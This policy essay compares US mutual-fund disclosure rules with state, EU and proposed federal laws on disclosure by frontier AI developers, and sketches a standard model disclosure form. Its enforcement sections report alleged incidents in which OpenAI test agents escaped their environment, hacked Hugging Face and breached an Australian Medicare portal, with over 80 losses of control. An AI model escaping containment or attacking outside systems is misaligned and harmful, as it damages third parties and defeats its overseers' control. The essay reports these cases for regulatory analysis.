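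In 2019, Schwab's fund earned 31.46% before expenses and Deutsche's earned 31.47%. On a $10,000 investment held for one year, Schwab charged $2 and Deutsche charged up to $506, depending on the share class. Some of Deutsche's charges were one-off, so investors who held the fund longer paid less per year. Over five years, Deutsche's Class A shares still cost about $151 a year, far more than Schwab's fund.

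The study tests a 2009 theory by the economist Bruce Carlin. In Carlin's model, some investors study the funds and buy the cheapest, while others find this too much trouble and choose at random. An expensive fund can attract only the people who choose at random, so it gains when funds are hard to compare. If the theory is right, expensive funds should also be more complex.

The researchers measured complex wording in four ways: how many funds share one prospectus, how much of the summary repeats sentences from the full text, how long the text is, and how many words it has per sentence. For complex fees, they combined five features into one score. These were the number of share classes, the presence of a load on purchases, the use of yearly 12b-1 distribution fees by funds without such a load, and the number of thresholds at which the loads for buying and for selling change. They then estimated,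 for funds sold to the public from 1994 to 2017:

Fee = b × complexity + year effect + unexplained difference

"Fee" is the yearly cost of a fund's most expensive share class, with any load spread over seven years. With the year effect, the researchers compared funds only with others in the same year, so a new SEC rule that affected every fund equally could not produce the result. The number b measures how closely fees and complexity go together, but does not imply that one causes the other.

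Across whole prospectuses, expensive funds repeated more text and shared their documents with more funds, but neither their prospectuses nor their sentences were clearly longer. In the short section on fees, expensive funds did worse on all four measures. A one-standard-deviation increase in complex wording there went with fees 28 to 45 basis points higher, or $28 to $45 a year on $10,000, and the same increase in the complexity of fee structures went with fees 35 to 52 basis points higher. These fee-section results come from just 28 funds.

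A fund with five share classes needs more words to explain its fees, so complex wording partly reflects a complex fee structure. The researchers therefore looked at passages where the fee structure shouldn't matter. Schwab's prospectus explained in 14 words that the fund aims to match the index's total return, while Deutsche's used 60 words to describe the same objective. Across the sample, expensive funds generally had longer statements of their objectives. They also wrote longer warnings that share prices can fall, and more often copied that warning unchanged from the full text into the summary.

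Differences in how investors prefer to pay don't explain the pattern here. Fund companies say that several share classes let investors choose the charges that suit them, such as a load for those who plan to stay a long time. But even the cheapest class of the expensive funds cost an average of 55.5 basis points, compared with 16.4 for the most expensive class of the cheap funds. The sponsors of expensive funds also didn't offer a wider range of other financial products.

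Other innocent explanations are also possible. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that managers who put little effort into cutting fees may also put little effort into writing clearly. Sponsors may also have copied formats that seemed to sell without knowing why they sold. The study did not measure how many investors chose an expensive fund because they were confused.

After the SEC introduced the summary prospectus in 2009, the most complex funds simplified their documents more than the others, so some of the earlier complexity was probably avoidable. But this is weak evidence because the change coincided with the financial crisis, and unusually complex documents might have moved toward the average anyway. In a later summary of the research, Xie, deHaan and colleagues recommended that the SEC limit the number and types of fees and standardize the wording of disclosures.

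### Plain English by formula

*Promise & Peril of Plain English* (Tucker and Xia, 2023) examined every summary prospectus that funds filed between 2010 and 2020. The SEC had hoped for a few pages in plain English, but the summaries were long, were getting longer, and took at least a college education to read.

Tucker and Xia found that funds with good past returns tended to have more readable summaries, and funds whose risk had increased tended to have less readable ones. Managers may want to obscure bad news, but a riskier fund also has more to explain, and its lawyers may add warnings after a loss. Because Tucker and Xia compared many kinds of funds, their results are weaker evidence about motive than those of the S&P 500 study.

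They recommend that the SEC use software to find unreadable documents. This would be cheap, but the software has to define readability. One measure in their appendix, the Automated Readability Index, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 4.71 × (letters and digits / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43

Schwab's objective has 50 letters and digits in 14 words and one sentence, which gives a grade of 2.4. Deutsche's has 306 in 60 words and two sentences, which gives a grade of 17.6. The formula correctly gives the harder text the higher grade, but few second-graders would understand the term "total return" in Schwab's objective. If the SEC set a maximum grade, a fund could meet it by splitting its sentences without explaining anything better. A score like this is more useful for choosing which documents an examiner should read.

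### Fashionable names

Many investors see a fund's name before anything else. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, studied funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style. Over the next year, these funds took in more money than expected, by an amount equal to 28% of their assets, but their performance did not improve. Funds whose holdings didn't match the new name attracted about as much extra money as those whose holdings did.

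Sponsors had a motive to rename their funds. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, an early draft of the study found that funds had lost about 5% more money than expected in the year before a name change. A sponsor that renames a fund may also advertise it more heavily, so the name may not account for the whole 28%. Funds whose holdings did not match their names had similar gains, which is better evidence that investors failed to check the holdings than that managers planned to deceive them.

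Some sponsors do change the portfolio along with the name. *Greenwashing with Style* (2023) covers 2,292 changes that added a term for environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing. It reports that these funds received 13.87% more money than expected over a year and that their ESG scores improved on average. Ordinary investors, however, put in extra money whether or not a particular fund's scores had improved. *Renaming with Purpose* also found real improvements in portfolios, but only mixed evidence that the new names attracted money.

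The SEC's names rule, Rule 35d-1 under the 1940 Act, applies regardless of a fund's motive. If a fund's name suggests a particular kind of investment, the fund must have a policy of keeping at least 80% of its assets in that kind. A $100 million technology fund can therefore put up to $20 million into other investments. In 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest an approach to investing, such as "growth" or "ESG", as ESG Dive reported.

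The SEC (2025) later gave funds six more months to comply with the new version, which has applied to fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets since June 11, 2026, and will apply to smaller groups from December 11, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Staff Publishes Additional Names Rule FAQs* (2026), an existing fund has until its first regular annual prospectus update on or after its group's date. If a fund in a large group ends its financial year in December, it may therefore not have to comply until about April 2027.

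Outsiders can't check the 80% figure without knowing which holdings a fund counts toward it. The 2023 amendments would have required funds to report this on Form N-PORT, along with their own definitions of the words in their names. In February 2026 the SEC postponed this requirement until November 2027 for fund groups with at least $10 billion and May 2028 for the rest, and proposed dropping it. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) puts the cost at $6,185 per fund per year. For a $1 billion fund, that is about 0.06 basis points, which seems a small cost for letting outsiders check compliance.

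Even perfect enforcement would not solve the whole problem, because a firm can still choose a truthful name for its sales appeal. Espenlaub, ul Haq and Khurshed (2017) found that name changes with no fundamental reason remained widespread after the SEC adopted the original names rule. These changes still attracted money, and the renamed funds as a group later underperformed.

A regulator can also use names to warn investors. Israel made certain funds add an exclamation mark to their names to signal a particular risk. *The Exclamation Mark of Cain* found that the mark reduced the money flowing into these funds, but that the funds then took on more of that risk. Perhaps their managers saw little to lose, since a slightly riskier fund got the same mark. A figure that rises with the risk would give managers more reason to hold back.

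### Easier benchmarks

A fund that changes its main benchmark has to keep showing the old index for only a year. After that, the prospectus can compare the fund's entire record with the new index, even though the fund chose that index when it already knew its earlier returns.

For *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected benchmarks by hand from funds' prospectuses. Between 2006 and 2018, 1,050 of the 2,870 funds in their sample changed benchmarks at least once, they write in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The indexes that funds added had returned 0.83% less over one year, and 4.81% less over ten, than the ones they already used.

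Suppose a fund gained 100% in ten years while its benchmark gained 103%. If the fund switches to an index that gained 4.8 percentage points less, which is roughly the average difference, it goes from trailing its benchmark by three points to beating it by almost two, even though its investors have earned the same return.

An honest manager may need a new benchmark because the fund's strategy has changed. But The Evidence-Based Investor reported that in an earlier draft of the study, 454 of 766 added indexes did not belong to the style that best matched the fund. Funds with high fees, poor performance and recent withdrawals were more likely to change benchmarks. In the five years after a change, the funds that changed benchmarks continued to underperform but attracted $70 million more than those that did not.

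This is stronger evidence of intent than the link between long sentences and high fees, because choosing an index is a specific decision and the new indexes were consistently easier to beat. But it is still a pattern across hundreds of funds, and any one of them may have had a good reason for its choice.

Riley and coauthors (2021) detect poorly matched benchmarks without relying on the fund's explanation, by comparing its holdings with those of many indexes to find the closest. Funds whose stated benchmark was not the closest index tended to be riskier than that benchmark. On average, they beat their stated benchmark but trailed the closest index.

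### Charges shaped around an official index

Firms can also game a single official number. Mexican workers choose a private firm to manage their pension savings. These firms charged one fee on contributions and another on the balance, and the government combined the two into one index to make comparison easier. *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (Duarte and Hastings, 2012) found that workers responded to the index and that firms changed their mix of fees to look better on it.

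In an invented example, the official index assumes a worker who contributes $1,000 a year and has a balance of $5,000. A firm cuts its charge on contributions from 10% to 2% and raises its charge on the balance from 1% to 2.2%.

| Worker | Old yearly cost | New yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Index's assumption: contributes $1,000, has $5,000 | $150 | $130 |
| Older worker: contributes $1,000, has $20,000 | $300 | $460 |
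| Unemployed worker: contributes nothing, has $5,000 | $50 | $110 |

The firm now looks cheaper in the official comparison but costs the other two workers much more. A regulator could detect this by applying the old and new charges to a sample of real accounts. This would show who gained and who lost, but not why the firm changed its charges. Firms in any market adjust their prices to what customers notice, and here the government had directed customers to the official comparison.

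### Rules for drafting the form

If the SEC can show that a fund holds too little of what its name suggests, it does not have to prove why the sponsor chose that name. A disclosure form can deal with the other tactics in the same way, by setting requirements that an examiner can check without knowing the firm's motives.

| Drafting rule | Tactic it addresses | What firms can still do |
|---|---|---|
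| Fix the calculation and show the result for several kinds of customer | Shaping charges around one assumed customer | Advertise when the number happens to look good |
| Fix the comparator, and judge past results against the one in use at the time | Switching to an easier benchmark | Promote a second, more flattering comparison elsewhere |
| Limit the length of each key answer and supply standard wording for facts that firms share | Burying fees and risks in text | Fill the space with vague sentences |
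| Require a data file with the entries behind each headline claim | Using a name or label that doesn't fit the contents | Define the label generously |
| Keep a public, dated record of every change | Dropping an unfavorable name, benchmark or figure | Hide an important change among trivial ones |

Funds already calculate their returns by a standard formula, but they can still choose when to advertise. If a fund loses 10% in one quarter, gains 4% in each of the next three and then loses 2%, its latest one-year return rises from 1.2% to 10.2%. The return rises despite the recent loss because the 10% loss has dropped out of the calculation. Requiring every firm to report on the same dates, and to show several periods, makes this kind of timing harder to exploit.

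Mullally and Rossi propose comparing each past return only with the benchmark index the fund named at the time. A fund that switched indexes in 2024 could use the new one from then on, but its 2023 results would still be compared with the old one. This would let a fund change its strategy without changing how its past performance is measured.

Length limits should apply to the key answers, since the S&P 500 study found no clear link between fees and the length of the whole prospectus. The limits also need legal support, because a lawyer who fears a lawsuit over an omission will resist a short answer. Tucker and Xia therefore want the SEC to clarify what liability a fund faces when it leaves a risk out of the summary but discloses it elsewhere.

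The data file has to contain the evidence behind the printed answers as well as the answers themselves. If it lists only "82% technology", a rating firm avoids retyping the figure, but nobody can challenge it without a list of the holdings that the fund counts as technology. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the individual test results behind a score and the test setup that produced them, because a developer can choose a favorable setup much as a fund can choose an index that is easy to beat.

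## What frontier developers must already publish

No law in force in December 2026 makes developers publish a frontier model's risks on a standard form like Form N-1A. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires them to publish safety information but lets them choose the layout. The European Union has a standard form for technical facts, but the completed form goes to regulators and business customers. Laws much like California's start to apply in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027.

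### What California requires

SB 53 covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later training the developer gives the model (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so the law applies. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, while fund law has no such revenue threshold.

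SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not require developers to report how often a model misreads a patient's notes, which a hospital might want to know.

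A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages these risks. The law lists ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The law does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two developers can choose different ones.

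The developer must then follow its own framework, much as a fund must follow the investment policies it chooses. But a fund needs a shareholder vote to change a fundamental policy, while a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The transparency report is the document closest to a prospectus, and a developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every covered developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

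A developer can put all this in its system card, so the system card now has a legal function. But SB 53 does not specify the report's order or length, the tests or the test setup. A five-page report and a 200-page system card can both comply without sharing a single test result. The law also does not require yearly updates, so a developer that does not substantially modify a model can leave its launch-day report unchanged for as long as the model is on sale.

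Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only inside the company. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements before passing it.

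*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this open-ended approach. Developers have most of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be out of date. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This is a good reason not to have fixed every test in 2025, but a weaker one for leaving out a common layout, because evidence is much less useful to lawmakers if every company presents it differently.

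### Incidents that nobody had to report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A cyberattack by a model that cost its victims $400 million but injured nobody would probably not count.

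In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack did not trigger California's disclosure rules, but OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information.

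The month before, an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. That breach stayed hidden for longer, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

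If the effects were minor, SB 53 probably did not require a report. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a California office that may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law does not mention sharing them with foreign governments or the owners of the systems that a model broke into. Customers would not have seen the report either, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only anonymized totals, in yearly reports that start in 2027.

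A shorter deadline might not have helped, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. A developer that takes eleven weeks to notice a breach and two days to report it would meet even a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 requires reports to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so officials can't tell from the required information whether the developer was slow to notice or slow to report. Requiring both dates would be an easy improvement, as would requiring developers to warn the owner of the affected system.

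### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally rather different from SB 53. The governor approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought the two laws close together, according to the privacy association IAPP's *The new frontier*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

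The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The final version also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and this may matter more in the long run. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which file standard reports. Depending on how it uses its power, the new office might turn a list of topics into a common form, as the SEC did for funds.

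Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

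According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Of the three states' requirements, this is the closest to the outside audit of a fund's accounts. But a fund's auditor applies accounting standards common to all funds, while the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed a framework it wrote itself. A developer with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily.

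The consulting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws together could act as a national standard, because the same few companies sell in all three states. It also warns that the federal government may challenge them. A December 2025 presidential order directed agencies to pressure states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy.

### The EU's form and its confidential report

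The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must meet the Act's requirements another way.

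The facts that every signatory reports in the Code's Model Documentation Form include the model's size and design, its release date and license, its intended uses, how the developer trained it and on what kinds of data, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The form marks who is entitled to each item: the Commission's AI Office, national regulators, or companies that build the model into their own products. Regulators receive their items only when they ask. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to publish it.

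A signatory puts its safety results in a separate Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. In the report, the developer must describe its evaluations and safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. It publishes a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act requires one standard public document, a summary of the training content that follows a Commission template, but this is mainly useful to people whose work or data the developer may have used.

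Funds must also give their regulator more information than they give the public, for example about their monthly holdings. The fear that traders will exploit these details is similar to the fear that criminals will exploit a description of a model's weaknesses. But funds publish their fees and returns in full, while in the EU most of the information that would help someone compare the safety of two models is in the confidential report.

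### The same questions, asked of each law

The table sets these rules beside those for American mutual funds.

| | Mutual funds | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Every fund sold to the public | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations |
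| What | Registration statement, prospectus, holdings, shareholder reports | Framework, transparency report, incident reports | Much the same, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Documentation form, model report, incident reports, training data summary |
| When | Before sale, then at least yearly | By release; incidents within 15 days | By release; incidents within 72 hours | By release; under the Code, incidents within 2 to 15 days |
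| Format | Fixed items, order and calculations, with data files | List of topics | List of topics | Standard form for technical facts, list of topics for risks |
| Who checks | SEC staff and examiners, outside auditors | Attorney general, after the fact | State agencies; auditors in Illinois | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Cost of a false statement | Damages or refunds to buyers, SEC penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

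The three states and the SEC differ most in how they check disclosures. Fund law provides for official comments on drafts and inspections of records, but SB 53 provides for neither. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and employees who work on safety may report concerns to the attorney general without losing their jobs, but no official routinely compares a transparency report with the tests behind it.

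The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer that only just exceeds $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. For one with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, while 3% would be $1.5 billion. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. The penalty section of SB 53 applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

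SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A fund has no such defense under section 11 of the Securities Act. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and customers cannot sue under Illinois's new law either.

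A good-faith exception makes some sense because a developer has to estimate what a model might do in untested conditions, while a fund can calculate its expense ratio exactly. A developer that was strictly liable for every wrong estimate would probably publish as little as the law allowed. The exception is harder to justify for simple facts, such as which tests the developer ran, how many attempts it gave the model and whether an outside evaluator took part. A disclosure law could apply the fund standard to those facts and limit the good-faith exception to forecasts.

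### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against deception and sabotage in all such models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said this reading was wrong but conceded the wording was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

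The developer wrote the rule, then interpreted it in the same document that reported its compliance. Stricter penalties for breaking its own framework give a company more reason to word that framework vaguely. Fund law partly solves this problem for fund names with its 80% rule. A framework would be easier to enforce if it had to state each threshold and safeguard in a form outsiders could check.

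California's larger case relies mainly on general state laws rather than SB 53. In August 2026, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

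Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that the company misled customers about its safeguards and did not follow its own policies. No court has ruled on these claims. If they succeed, general consumer law will have covered conduct that the specialized disclosure law missed, much as the SEC can apply broad anti-fraud rules to a prospectus that technically answers every item.

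The case also shows how much a regulator loses without a right to inspect records. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The two figures may measure different things, and without a common definition of an incident, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the more than 80 losses of control the public knows about.

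### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

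The researchers had changed the indicators, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. A fund that switched its benchmark could produce a similar break in its record. The gap between IBM and xAI is better evidence, since both faced the same questions in the same year. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect.

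The index measures how much a company discloses, so a developer could score well by describing an unsafe model thoroughly. It also covers matters that California's SB 53 leaves out, such as training data, so a company could comply fully with that law and still score poorly. Researchers can use later editions to see whether the new laws change what companies disclose, provided that they keep a core set of indicators the same.

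### Auditors by the end of the month

The federal government has no disclosure law for frontier models, but it has an agreement with six companies. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set December 31 as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by the companies' boards.

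Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the agreement is nonbinding, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their own examiners, the arrangement Commissioner Healy complained of in 1940. A later section describes what an outside evaluator found when it reviewed one developer's risk report.

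California passed two laws in September to regulate AI auditors. One sets criteria for independent AI verification organizations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit a company's compliance with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Until the registry opens, readers of audit summaries will have little official help in judging an auditor's competence.

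In November, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California go further. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

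### Bills that would let the government block a model

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would have made the three states' approach federal law (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). By December, three stronger proposals had replaced it at the center of the debate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

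| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | A license, which a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Power to block a model that appears unacceptably dangerous, with federal safety standards |

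The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, including victims such as Hugging Face, whom a disclosure law for buyers does not protect. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which they think is far too long at the current pace of progress.

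These powers go well beyond those of the SEC. The argument for broader powers is that a dangerous model, unlike a bad fund, can seriously harm people who never chose to buy it. The objection is that a regulator has to judge the danger correctly before the model is widely used, relying on tests whose results depend on how they are set up.

In one respect, the federal government may already be closer to licensing than its laws suggest. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach to releases. Yet Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the rules for reviewing models were still secret in September 2026, and that large companies had read them while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. By contrast, Form N-1A is public, so a new fund sponsor knows what the SEC will ask.

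Disclosure would still be necessary if models were licensed. A hospital could tell from a license only that a model had passed, not how two licensed models compare on the work it needs done. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so even if one were enacted, developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports in California.

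## Drafting a standard disclosure for a frontier model

The state laws give developers a list of topics to address. A disclosure form for AI models has to turn those topics into exact questions so that the answers can be compared. Its drafter must first decide what counts as one model, when the developer has to refile, and how much the public sees. Most items in a fund prospectus have some counterpart in AI disclosure, but the expense ratio does not, because the worst risks of an AI model have no agreed unit and fall largely on people who never bought it.

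### Three proposals to borrow from

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlines a law that would require each large developer to publish a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it, and release a system card with every new model. Developers could redact secrets and dangerous details if they briefly identified and justified each redaction. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the developer would have 30 days to correct them. Like California's law, the proposal lets developers choose the tests and the layout. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that do serious harm against the intent of their developers and users. It does not clearly cover a criminal deliberately using a model to hack a power grid.

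Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, published a much shorter alternative. Perault's *AI Model Facts* suggests a fact sheet with six items: the date the model's knowledge ends, its release date, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and results on well-established benchmarks (standard tests, not market indexes). Perault argues that long disclosures favor large companies, which have lawyers to check every line, over start-ups that may not have a general counsel.

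Most of this label is easy to fill in for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists its knowledge cutoff as May 18, 2026, and its release date as November 17. These dates would help a customer avoid an outdated model. But only the benchmark results relate to how well the model works, and the label doesn't have to include anything about safety.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes disclosure mainly to governments. Each national government would keep a largely confidential database of frontier models, recording each model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results. Developers would file before deployment, and any business using a frontier model would have to check that it is registered. This check could enforce the law better than a fine, because an unregistered model would lose its customers.

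| | Anthropic's framework | AI Model Facts | Model registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | Users | The government |
| Main contents | Safety framework, test results, safeguards | Six basic facts | Technical details, security, test results |
| When to update | New model or substantial new capability | New model, or a material item the developer knows is wrong | Before deployment, then a check twice a year |
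| Test setup | Developer chooses and summarizes it | Not specified | Developer chooses and reports it |

All three leave out a common test setup, which readers need to compare the results. The rest of the design can borrow from each: a short public sheet, a justified list of redactions, and a confidential file for officials.

### What to register

OpenAI's filings from the autumn of 2026 show why the form needs to define what each disclosure covers. The company first documented two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two weeks later it updated both models without renaming them and published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It documented another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Astra card also has an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A customer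 has to know this history to find the right document.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two products built on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A filing that covered only the underlying model would omit the safeguards that distinguish the two products.

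Fund law already handles both situations, using series for separate portfolios and share classes for different charges on the same portfolio. A developer could likewise file once as a company, describing its safety framework and security practices and naming the officer responsible. Each model version would be a series with its own summary, and any retraining would create a new version even if the name stayed the same. Each set of safeguards and tools would be a class with its own column of results. Fable and Mythos would then share a filing but have separate columns, as would Astra and dots.

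McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. This works for a regulator looking for the greatest danger, but less well for customers, many of whom buy the cheaper models, which may be easier to trick. The form should let related models share answers about training but require separate test results for every model on sale.

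Some companies adapt a model that another developer has released for anyone to download. Perault would exempt them from the label because they can't know how the original developer trained it. But they know what they changed, and further training can weaken safeguards, so a sensible rule would make them name the original model and report their own tests.

### When the developer must refile

Anthropic proposes requiring new documentation when a model gains a substantial new capability. That trigger would not cover a developer loosening a safeguard, which lets more people use capabilities the model already has. Perault's trigger, a material change the developer knows about, would cover this, but it gives the developer little reason to look for changes it doesn't already know about.

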